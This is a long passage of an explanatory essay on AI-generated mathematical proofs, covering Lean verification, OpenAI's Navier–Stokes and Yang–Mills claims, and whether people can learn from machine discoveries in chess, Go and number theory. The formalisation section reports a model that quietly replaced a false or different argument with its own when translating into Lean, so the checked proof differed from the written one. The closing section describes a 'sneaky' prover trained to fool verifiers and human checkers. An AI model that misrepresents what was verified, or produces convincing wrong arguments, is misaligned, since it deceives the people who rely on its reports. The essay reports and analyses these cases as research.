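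Someone who agrees with Deutsch can point out that physicists understand theories at twenty-five that they couldn't understand at twelve, with the same brain, so failing to understand something now is poor evidence that one never could. Patel pressed Deutsch on this by asking whether the 21 to 24% of American adults in the lowest group of a literacy survey, some of whom can't find the expiry date on a driving licence, could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes. He thinks a group that large can't have defective brains. In his view, they lack the background knowledge of an educated culture and could learn it if they wanted to enough.

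The gap therefore supports one side if training explains it and the other if ability does, and the research on how students differ doesn't settle which explanation is right. But few of the findings suggest that there are concepts ordinary students could never form, so the gap is better evidence for a limit of time than for cognitive closure. If a theory took a typical student 300 years to learn, instead of the ten or so for Yang–Mills theory, someone who learned three times as fast would still need 100, and nobody would ever understand it unless someone found a shorter route.

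Physicists have no result like Gödel's that guarantees such a theory exists. The laws of nature may be short enough to learn, even if their consequences aren't. Deutsch told Patel that the laws might contain a function that no computer can evaluate in every case. Physicists could then write the function down and study its properties, but they could never work out some predictions.

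## What happened when AI proved theorems that experts could not follow?

Before 2026, proofs that nobody could read in full were rare, and people had planned them. Hales knew why his proof of the Kepler conjecture should work long before a computer checked every step. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems began to produce long proofs largely by themselves. Mathematicians accepted several of the theorems well before they understood the arguments, mainly because the proofs came with computer-checkable versions in Lean.

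### How Lean checks a proof

An author who uses Lean, whether a person or an AI, writes the theorem in Lean's programming language and then writes the argument for it. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a number m is even if there is some number a with m = a + a. The proof starts from two such numbers, m = a + a and n = b + b, and has to supply a number c with m + n = c + c. The obvious choice is c = a + b, which leaves one thing to show:

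(a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b)

A reader can see at once that the two sides of a simple equation are equal. A complete formal proof gets from the left side to the right in several small steps, each naming the rule that allows it, such as x + y = y + x. A program called the kernel then compares each rule with the expression and accepts the step only if they match exactly, without any information about what the theorem is for.

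Hardly anyone writes such small steps by hand. A mathematician types a command such as "ring", and Lean runs another program that looks for the steps. These programs are large and may contain mistakes, and an AI that writes a whole proof may make mistakes too, but the kernel checks whatever they produce. The kernel has only several thousand lines of code, so a programmer can read all of it, and people have written independent versions to recheck the same proofs. An author can type "sorry" to make Lean accept a gap temporarily, but Lean reports any proof that depends on one.

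The kernel could still have a bug, like the one that briefly let Coq accept false theorems, but this is much less likely than a mistake in a thousand pages of prose. So a reader who trusts the kernel can skip even a million-line proof, but still has to read the statement of the theorem. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, people must check that the statement in Lean is logically equivalent to the one they wanted to prove.

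This can go wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution, and r as 1/(n + 1). The book then gives the identity (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Suppose the equation is x + y = n, where x and y are also natural numbers. It always has a solution, because x can be n and y can be 0, so no such n exists and r has no meaning.

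Lean has an operation that finds the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, and by convention it returns 0 if the set is empty. If a translator uses this operation, n becomes 0 and r becomes 1. Lean then accepts the proof about (r + 1)², although the textbook's remark did not refer to anything.

### Can a fluid break down?

The first of the famous AI proofs concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers and forecasters use to calculate how air and water move. They apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to every point of a fluid:

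∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity and p is its pressure. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as the flow carries it along. The terms on the right are the causes of this acceleration, in order: friction within the fluid (whose strength is ν), differences in pressure, and any outside force f, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. Another equation expresses the condition that the fluid can't be compressed.

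Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed somewhere in a finite time. A simpler equation, dv/dt = v², shows how this can happen. If v starts at 1, the solution is v = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 10 when t is 0.9 and 100 when t is 0.99, and has no value when t is 1. The term (u·∇)u in the fluid equations also multiplies the velocity by something that grows with the velocity, so it might cause the same runaway growth. Friction counteracts this by evening out differences in speed. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but for the next 90 years nobody knew whether they always stay smooth.

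No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so a breakdown would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid, because they treat it as continuous when it consists of molecules.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offered its million-dollar prize for proving any one of four statements. Statement A says that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth in unlimited space, and B says the same for a space that repeats itself. Statements C and D say that a fluid can break down in these two spaces, and they let the solver choose a smooth outside force.

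Writing such statements in Lean turned out to be harder than it looks. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal versions of the prize problems, needed repeated corrections to its Navier–Stokes entry during 2026. An April correction closed a "vacuous-domain loophole", which arises because any claim about every member of an empty collection is automatically true. For example, every even prime above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. A June correction removed a version that apparently joined several of the official statements with "or". One of those statements says that an unforced fluid always stays smooth, and another says that some fluid breaks down. At least one of the two must be true, so anyone could have proved the combined version by pure logic, without learning anything about fluids. The faulty version came back in July and was removed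 again in September.

### Ten thousand agents

Statement C is hard to prove even though a mathematician can choose the force. He could invent any motion that reaches infinite speed, put it into the equation and let the force f be whatever is left over. But f would normally become infinite too, and an infinite force would itself cause the breakdown. He needs a motion in which the acceleration, pressure and friction all become enormous but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

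Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had come close. According to Quanta Magazine, they combined an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a solution that breaks down. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth enough to qualify for the prize. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls them the heroes of the story.

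OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company heard a rumour on 1 September 2026 that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It had just begun training a new model that was unusually good at mathematics, so it set the model to work on all the open prize problems. The model ran as many separate agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to others in their group. Different groups received different versions of each problem.

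OpenAI's staff also gave the agents some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, and proved that such a fluid can break down even with no outside force. The result surprised the staff, who then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler proof. The staff later used another AI program to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. So the staff steered the search, though OpenAI doesn't claim that they supplied the mathematics.

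The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. They proved statements C and D about 88 hours after the first agents started, and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. In the proof, a fluid at rest begins to swirl under a smooth force. The swirl spirals inward, stretches out like spaghetti, and speeds up as it shrinks, but its total energy stays finite.

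While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word on average). Reading that much ordinary English would take one person over 3,000 years full-time. The written proof has 166 pages. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the cost of the computing at $6 million to $10 million, using the company's public prices.

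Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been using AI to work on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it has admitted, but OpenAI denies using their work.

### Accepted but not understood

Two weeks after the announcement, few mathematicians thought the result was wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Lean code had compiled, meaning Lean had accepted it, and that there seemed to be a consensus that the proof was correct. But he also said that "the paper is not written for humans" and that, as it stood, it didn't teach them much. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

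Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how its ideas might be useful elsewhere. A reader can check a lemma (a result proved on the way to a larger one) without learning why the proof needs it. A reader who checked all 166 pages this way would know that every step was correct, but couldn't tell a colleague how the proof works or use its method on another problem.

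This matters more for Navier–Stokes than for some problems, because the answer has little practical use by itself. Engineers won't design aeroplanes differently because an idealised fluid can reach infinite speed under a carefully chosen force. Buckmaster told NPR that mathematicians hoped for "a new toolkit" for complicated flows, which might lead to better models of turbulence and lift. They would have to get that toolkit from the proof.

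Twenty-five Fields Medal winners made the same point more generally in a letter of 11 September. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, they wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. They added that mathematicians also use problems to develop students' skills, which takes time and human contact. This training could suffer even if every AI proof were beautifully written.

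Mathematicians learned that statement C is true, which few would have expected ten years earlier, according to Córdoba. They also learned that it was possible to get from a rough force to a smooth one, so his and Martínez-Zoroa's approach had been worth pursuing. NPR's headline, that humanity had learned nothing so far, therefore overstates the case. The mathematicians were also complaining after only two weeks with a paper that its publisher had hurried out, whereas the referees of the Kepler proof had four years. Gómez-Serrano thought the paper could advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

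Hurry may explain part of the difficulty. Buckmaster and Alpöge published their own results early because of OpenAI's, and Buckmaster apologised that one of their papers "can only be described as AI slop". But he told NPR that their introduction contained all the key ideas. Two people who had worked on the subject for a year could evidently identify the key ideas in a machine's proof, given some time.

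### The proof that Lean checked was a different one

On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the proof Lean had checked differed in places from the proof in the Navier–Stokes paper, although both were of the same theorem. A reader who got stuck on page 95 of the paper would therefore have been reasonable but not quite right to assume that a computer had checked it.

They began with a simple example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof and asked it to write this argument in Lean. The false proof factorises the polynomial as

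p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

and says that both factors are never negative for these values of x. You can see that the factorisation is wrong by setting x to 0, which makes the right side −1, although p(0) is 1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. The correct factorisation squares the other bracket:

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

Now the theorem follows easily, because a square is never negative and neither is x + 1 when x is at least −1. The model found this factorisation and used it to write a proof that Lean accepted. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" would have concluded that the original argument was sound.

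In another test, the model received a correct argument about the sum of certain products in a table of numbers and returned a shorter correct argument that left out the original's main idea. This was acceptable in Lean, which checks only whether an attempt proves the theorem and has no information about the prose it came from. An AI that formalises a proof usually writes an attempt, runs Lean, and revises until Lean accepts it. If a step in the prose is false, the AI can get a proof accepted only by replacing that step.

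### Four derivatives or five

The same thing happened on a larger scale in the Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns functions of two variables that repeat, like a wallpaper pattern. An operation N takes a function's rate of change in one fixed direction. The lemma runs this backwards. Given F, it finds the function N⁻¹F whose rate of change in that direction is F, and it limits how large that function can be. Write ‖G‖ₘ for the largest size that G or any of its derivatives up to the m-th reaches. Then Bastounis and colleagues compare these two limits:

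Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that depend on m but not on F. The paper controls m derivatives of the answer using the size of m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean code uses m + 5. The Lean result is weaker because it requires more information about F for the same kind of conclusion.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite sum. Both split F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, where a large |k| means a short, rapid wave. Running N backwards can make a wave larger by a factor of about |k|. Each extra derivative of F that stays within a limit makes the waves smaller by a factor of about |k|. So with four extra derivatives, the waves in the answer shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|³. The number of pairs at a distance of about |k| grows in proportion to |k|, so the total behaves like

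1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + …

which is finite. With only three extra derivatives it would behave like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. The Lean proof instead uses waves that shrink like 1/|k|⁴. That makes the sum converge more easily, but it takes a fifth derivative.

This probably doesn't affect anything important. The functions in the lemma are smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order, and the paper explains why only four are needed in a short argument that a specialist can check by hand. But the Lean code can't be the reason to believe the paper's version.

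A second, deeper mismatch is in the proof that two solutions of the equations with the same starting conditions must be identical. Part of the paper's proof limits an integral that involves the difference in the solutions' pressures. The Lean code limits the same integral by a different quantity, using a different method, and neither limit can simply replace the other. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment. The paper uses a theorem from an earlier publication here, and the Lean proof does not. That may be why the two differ, since a published theorem can be used in Lean only after someone has formalised it.

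Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but say it doesn't show that the written proof is correct. They make no claim about whether that proof is correct. Hansen thinks the mismatch between the code and the written proof is unlikely to be fatal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

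OpenAI could also point out that it had described the code as a formalisation of the "results presented in" its papers, which doesn't mean that every step was translated. That would be a fair defence of the theorem, but wouldn't help mathematicians who want to learn from the proof. They have about 166 pages of difficult prose that no computer has checked. The proof that was checked is a separate one that hardly anyone will read. If mathematicians can't follow a step in the prose, they don't know whether they have missed something or the step is wrong. Readers of Mochizuki's papers have the same problem, although readers of OpenAI's papers at least know that the theorem is true.

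### Faithful translation

An AI could instead try to translate every definition and step of a text exactly. This is much harder, as Meta found in the spring of 2026. It announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and Lean users then examined the results. Meta had claimed that 56% of the statements in one book were translated, but a reader quoted by Bastounis and colleagues could not find a single one without a fatal error. Meta had mostly used other AI systems to test whether the translations were faithful.

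Bastounis and his co-authors also prove that no computer program could translate faithfully in every case. Their argument uses textbook definitions like the one above, where n is the smallest number for which an equation has no solution. A faithful translator must refuse to translate if there is no such number. But no program can decide this for every equation, even with an imaginary device that could tell whether any given program will ever stop. They conclude that faithful translation in general is harder than any computational problem.

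The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because it is about a translator that never fails on any text, including texts constructed to be undecidable. Mathematicians can't decide every such case either, but they translate ordinary papers into Lean quite well. The mistakes in the textbooks and the Navier–Stokes proof had nothing to do with undecidable equations. They are better evidence that translations need checking than the theorem is.

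Bastounis and his colleagues describe comparing the prose with the code for their two examples as delicate and very time-consuming. They also used GPT-6 Astra to look for differences, and for Lemma 8.6 it pointed out the extra derivative in under four minutes. But they had told it which lemma to look at and what they suspected, which made the task much easier than searching the whole paper. They argue that translating the Lean proof back into English and discarding the original paper wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would still have to check the new English against the code.

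### Five physicists and a million lines

OpenAI announced the Yang–Mills result on 26 October, along with other results that it released in different ways. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, the company published its new mathematics for anyone to explain. It also published a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain problems, and asked a group that included the scientists who had proposed the hypothesis to explain the result. It gave the physics only to a committee of five physicists, who would decide when to release it.

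The committee members were Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe had written the official description of the prize problem with Witten. OpenAI assembled the committee, which is a reason for some caution, although the members later criticised the company's work in public.

The committee had 1,147 pages of prose, and Mint puts the Lean code at around a million lines. At 15 pages every working day, one person would need about 15 weeks to read the prose alone. The committee didn't try to read it all before giving its verdict. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and the statement in Lean were the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the code agreed with the written treatment. A week later they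 declared themselves satisfied.

The Navier–Stokes problem can be stated using only familiar ideas such as velocity, smoothness and energy, yet the contributors who wrote the statement in Lean still made mistakes. Stating the Yang–Mills problem was itself part of the difficulty, because Jaffe and Witten had no precise definition of the theory to offer. Whoever writes the theorem in Lean therefore has to decide which properties a mathematical object needs to count as a Yang–Mills theory. If they require too few, an object that isn't a Yang–Mills theory may qualify. For example, a theory whose particles don't interact can satisfy many of the usual axioms for a quantum field.

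On 25 November Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Lean had accepted that theorem, and only someone who knew the physics could have seen the weakness. The physicists then wrote stronger tests of their own, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

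### What kind of existence?

Peter Woit's objection that the prize problem excludes "weak-existence" turns on an idea called compactness, which is easier to see with numbers. Consider the sequence

0.9, −0.9, 0.99, −0.99, 0.999, −0.999, …

All of the sequence's members lie between −1 and 1. A theorem guarantees that any infinite sequence within such a range has a subsequence that approaches a limit. Here the positive members approach 1 and the negative ones approach −1. But someone who knew only the range and the theorem couldn't say what the limit was or whether there was more than one.

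Mathematicians can construct a quantum field theory in a similar way. They replace space and time with a grid of points in a finite box, where everything is well defined, then make the grid finer and the box larger. If they can show that the quantities they care about stay within fixed bounds, compactness guarantees at least one limiting theory. It doesn't establish whether a different sequence of boxes would lead to a different theory, or whether the limiting theory has a mass gap.

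According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, a second-hand account of comments by South African researchers, the paper accompanying the result acknowledges that it proves neither that the theory in infinite space is unique nor that the theory has a mass gap. That fits Woit's description, although Mint reports that the committee judged that the model had solved the existence part of the problem.

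The physicists and Woit could both be right about the mathematics. They disagree about whether the submission establishes enough, and Woit thinks it doesn't. A footnote in the official description gives the mass gap and the axioms as examples of the further properties a solver must establish. Woit's reading of the footnote seems more natural, since the mass gap is the first example and the proof doesn't address it. The committee's stronger tests were meant to show that the theory is really Yang–Mills theory, not that it meets the conditions for a prize. Even a million lines of correct Lean can't settle the disagreement, because it depends on what two physicists meant by "exists" in 2000.

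Witten, one of the two, calls the proof a "very important milestone" in Mint, but doubts that it will change how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory. He expects more from a proof of the mass gap, which might help explain why quarks bind together, but guesses that it is "pretty far off" because the AI would have no earlier work like Balaban's to build on. In Head Topics, Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist in Johannesburg, says he thinks the result shows that language models can carry out long and difficult arguments when someone has fixed the goal, a strategy already exists and a computer can verify the answer.

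The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on. Lean can't detect missing credit because it only checks whether each step is valid. To trace an idea to its source, a reader usually has to recognise it, which is hard in a proof they don't fully understand.

The physicists kept the 1,147 pages to themselves for a month, and many of their colleagues objected. At a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October, mathematicians said such secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress, Hindustan Times reports. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues defended a short, fixed delay, since readers needed to know about the weak theorem and the missing credit. But they agreed that a group shouldn't set the rules it applies, and they released everything they still had. They marked each item as unassessed,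 listed the problems they already knew of, and said they would recruit experts and hold meetings to help people understand the results.

### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

Five physicists could spend weeks on one theorem because it was famous. Most AI proofs won't get that much attention. On 6 October, the day Bastounis and his colleagues published their criticism, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes proof (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Engadget reports that they solve or make progress on 372 major problems.

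At three days per manuscript, which is in line with Thurston's estimate for a paper in one's own subfield, one person would need about nine years to read them all, and nobody specializes in all the subjects they cover. A few hundred mathematicians could divide the work and finish in a week or two if they put their own research aside and the manuscripts were as readable as the papers Thurston had in mind, but the Navier–Stokes paper suggests that the manuscripts are harder to read.

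Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. Someone still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, and the manuscript's argument may differ from the one Lean checked. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, told the Royal Society meeting that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

The other manuscripts have no complete formal proof, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors. A mathematician who wants to rely on one of those results has to follow the argument or find a colleague who can.

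## Can people learn what machines discover?

Someone who has learned an idea from a machine should be able to use it on a new problem without the machine's help. This is a harder test than agreeing with every step of a proof. Board games are well suited to this test because programs have played chess and Go far better than people for years, and researchers can measure how good each move is.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

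Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it might use ideas that no person has had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

For each position, AlphaZero's neural network produces long lists of numbers. The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to another list of the same length, called a concept vector. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the idea is present in the position.

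AlphaZero chooses a line of play after comparing it with others, so the researchers looked for vectors that score positions in the chosen line higher than those in a rejected one. Suppose the network produced only three numbers per position, (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) scores them 5 and 3, as required, while (0, 0, 1) scores them 1 and 4. The chosen line had to score higher at every move and against several rejected lines. Among the vectors that met these conditions, the researchers took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero and so keeps the idea simple.

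Many of these vectors stood for familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. They trained it on other positions that illustrated the concept, then tested it again. This removed 97.6% of the vectors. Next they tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and in grandmasters' games, and kept only those that AlphaZero's games matched better. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors.

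The grandmasters first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four of the surviving concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept to them, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's solutions | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
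|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

Schut and colleagues describe no control group of grandmasters who took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Some of the gain may therefore have come from easier puzzles in the second test, since four puzzles per concept is too few for differences in difficulty to even out. They also acknowledge that the solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. When they taught the programs, they dealt with a similar problem by training one program on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It improved much less than a program trained on a concept's own positions. A comparable test for people would show some grandmasters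 the solutions to unrelated puzzles, but there are very few world champions to recruit.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, to attack a knight. Black pushed a pawn to drive the bishop away, and it retreated to the grandmaster's square. AlphaZero took an extra move to get there, but the pawn's advance had weakened the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

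The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles at first and two of four new ones afterwards. The researchers published two puzzles for the concept, but they say it isn't clear exactly what those two have in common. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, they probably learned it as a chunk that a player can recognise but may be unable to put into words.

### Copied moves in Go

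Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and players could soon study with similar programs at home. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used a strong program to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the best move available. The quality of play changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

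The players' improvement doesn't seem to come only from memorising the programs' moves. About 40% of their moves matched the program's first choice, but the other 60% improved too. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the records had played before, which makes it practically impossible to memorise the best reply in advance. Yet moves 21 to 50 also got better, as did replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's best line.

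Shin and colleagues also identified the move in each game that first created an unrecorded sequence. Before the programs appeared, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality scale. Afterwards, the gap was only 0.09 points, and professionals were leaving known sequences earlier in the game. They had evidently become better at inventing moves as well as recalling them.

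However, a move that differs from a program's first choice may be its second choice, which a player could also have memorised. This objection is weaker for the middle of the game, where the positions were new. A player can also copy a general habit from a program, such as making a certain exchange early, without knowing why it works. The study shows that players could apply what they learned to new positions, but it does not show whether they could explain it.

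Other evidence suggests that the programs caused the improvement. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, but their peers did. Younger players gained much more than older ones.

Go players copied programs a good deal. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same moves as a program. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, which covers games from 1600 to 2024, finds that the mix of first and second moves changed unusually fast in 2018, but that the rate of change then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. Players may have adopted a batch of new openings and then kept using them. The slowdown doesn't contradict the findings on quality, since players can open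 the same way and still play better later in the game.

Go players also had an advantage that readers of a machine's proof lack. They could try any move and immediately see the program's estimate of how much it had weakened their position. A 166-page proof contains one approach that works, but readers can't learn from it what would have gone wrong with the others.

### An amateur's question

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old in England with no advanced training in mathematics, gave ChatGPT a problem that specialists had failed to solve for 60 years. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that he used a single prompt and didn't know the problem's history. The model worked on it for 80 minutes, according to a copy of the chat quoted in the online discussion *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. Price sent the answer to Kevin Barreto,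 a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who realised it might be important and alerted experts.

The problem is number 1196 in a collection of more than 1,000 left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The set {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {3, 5, 12} isn't, because 3 divides 12. Erdős gave each number n greater than 1 the weight

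1 / (n × log n)

where log is the natural logarithm, and added up the weights of all the numbers in a set. With two colleagues, he conjectured in 1966 that if every member of a primitive set is very large, the total can hardly exceed 1. More exactly, the upper limit approaches 1 as the smallest allowed member grows. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had proved a limit of about 1.399 but could not get it down to 1.

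### Walking down from twelve

The idea behind the new proof is easier to understand as a walk from a number down to 1. Each step divides the current number by one of its factors to reach a smaller number. A walk from 12 might go to 6, then 3, then 1. Every number on the walk divides all the earlier ones. No member of a primitive set divides another, so a walk can visit at most one member of the set.

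Now suppose that chance decides which factor to divide by at each step. For a primitive set A, the chances of visiting its different members can't add up to more than 1:

Σ P(the walk visits n) ≤ 1, added up over every n in A

So if a random walk visits every large number n with probability at least 1/(n log n), Erdős's total for any primitive set of large numbers can't exceed 1 either. Mathematicians then need to find only one such walk instead of examining every possible primitive set.

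Earlier work had in effect used a walk that always divides by the largest prime factor, so from 12 it goes to 4, then 2, then 1. Tao (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, explains that this walk increasingly favours numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small. It doesn't visit numbers in the proportions that Erdős's weights require, and a simple argument using it gives a limit of about 1.78 instead of 1.

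The new walk can divide n by any prime or power of a prime that divides it. It divides by a given power of the prime p with probability log p / log n. From 12, the walk can first divide by 2, 3 or 4.

| Divide by | Arrive at | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 28% |
| 3 | 4 | 44% |
| 4 | 3 | 28% |

The chances add up to 100% because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, so log 12 = log 2 + log 2 + log 3. The same holds for every whole number above 1. You can also use this walk to check the argument on the primitive set {3, 4}. The walk has a 44% chance of visiting 4 and a 39% chance of visiting 3, either directly or by way of 6, for a total of 83%. The other 17% of the time, it goes from 12 to 6 to 2 and misses both.

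This walk is still more likely to remove large primes but doesn't always do so, which corrects the bias of the older walk. Proving that it visits large numbers often enough takes further work. One version of the proof reverses the walk, so that it starts at 1 and multiplies instead of dividing, and can reach numbers of any size. With small corrections, the limit is 1, as Erdős and his colleagues had guessed.

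The formula for the chances comes from the von Mangoldt function, which is standard in number theory, but nobody had thought of using it for this kind of problem. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Lichtman compared the approach to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of convention and taste (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*).

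### What the specialists did next

ChatGPT's own text was "actually quite poor", Lichtman told Scientific American, and an expert had to work out what it meant. The model did not present its argument quite in terms of the walk. Tao, Lichtman, Price, Barreto and four others developed that framework afterwards. They shortened the proof, connected it with the older work and published a first version of a paper within a few weeks.

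Tao reports that they also used the idea to settle three more open conjectures about primitive sets and to give shorter proofs of two known theorems, one of which Lichtman had originally proved for his doctorate. Two other mathematicians, Will Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky, found versions of several results for objects other than whole numbers. Tao also uses the method to prove, in a few lines, a classic theorem about collections of sets. That suggests he understands which parts of the argument depend on whole numbers.

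This is the best evidence so far that mathematicians can learn from an AI proof, though it doesn't fully meet the test of working unaided. Tao says the new results came from pen-and-paper work, AI systems working alone, and people suggesting key inequalities for AI tools to test or prove. He told Scientific American that the discovery's long-term importance was still uncertain.

The proof was easier to absorb than the Navier–Stokes proof partly because it was short. Castelvecchi reported in May 2026 that AI models could write proofs of at most three or four pages, a limit they far exceeded within months. But short proofs can be baffling, as some of Mochizuki's were. Specialists in primitive sets already knew the von Mangoldt function, random walks and most of the surrounding argument. They had to change one rule in a method they already used, though they had not described it in this way.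 Someone who already had the right chunks could learn the whole discovery as a single new item.

It also helped that anyone can try the method on small numbers, as with 12 above, and see where the old walk and the new one differ. A reader of the Navier–Stokes paper has no such simple case to practise on. The problem also attracted eight people who wanted to understand the answer, including one of the world's best-known mathematicians. Some other short AI proofs may contain equally useful ideas that nobody has looked for.

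### Rewarding arguments that readers can check

Developers could train a model to write more clearly instead of leaving experts to clean up its text. Training a model only to get the right answers can make its solutions harder to follow. In an early attempt at OpenAI to address this, described in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded solutions that were both correct and easy to check.

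Researchers trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, played two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and as a "sneaky" prover it earned them for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process. The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover solved more problems correctly.

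They also asked people to check solutions under a time limit. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although the training had used only a small model as the reader. The same training also made the sneaky prover better at misleading people, who judged its solutions less accurately.

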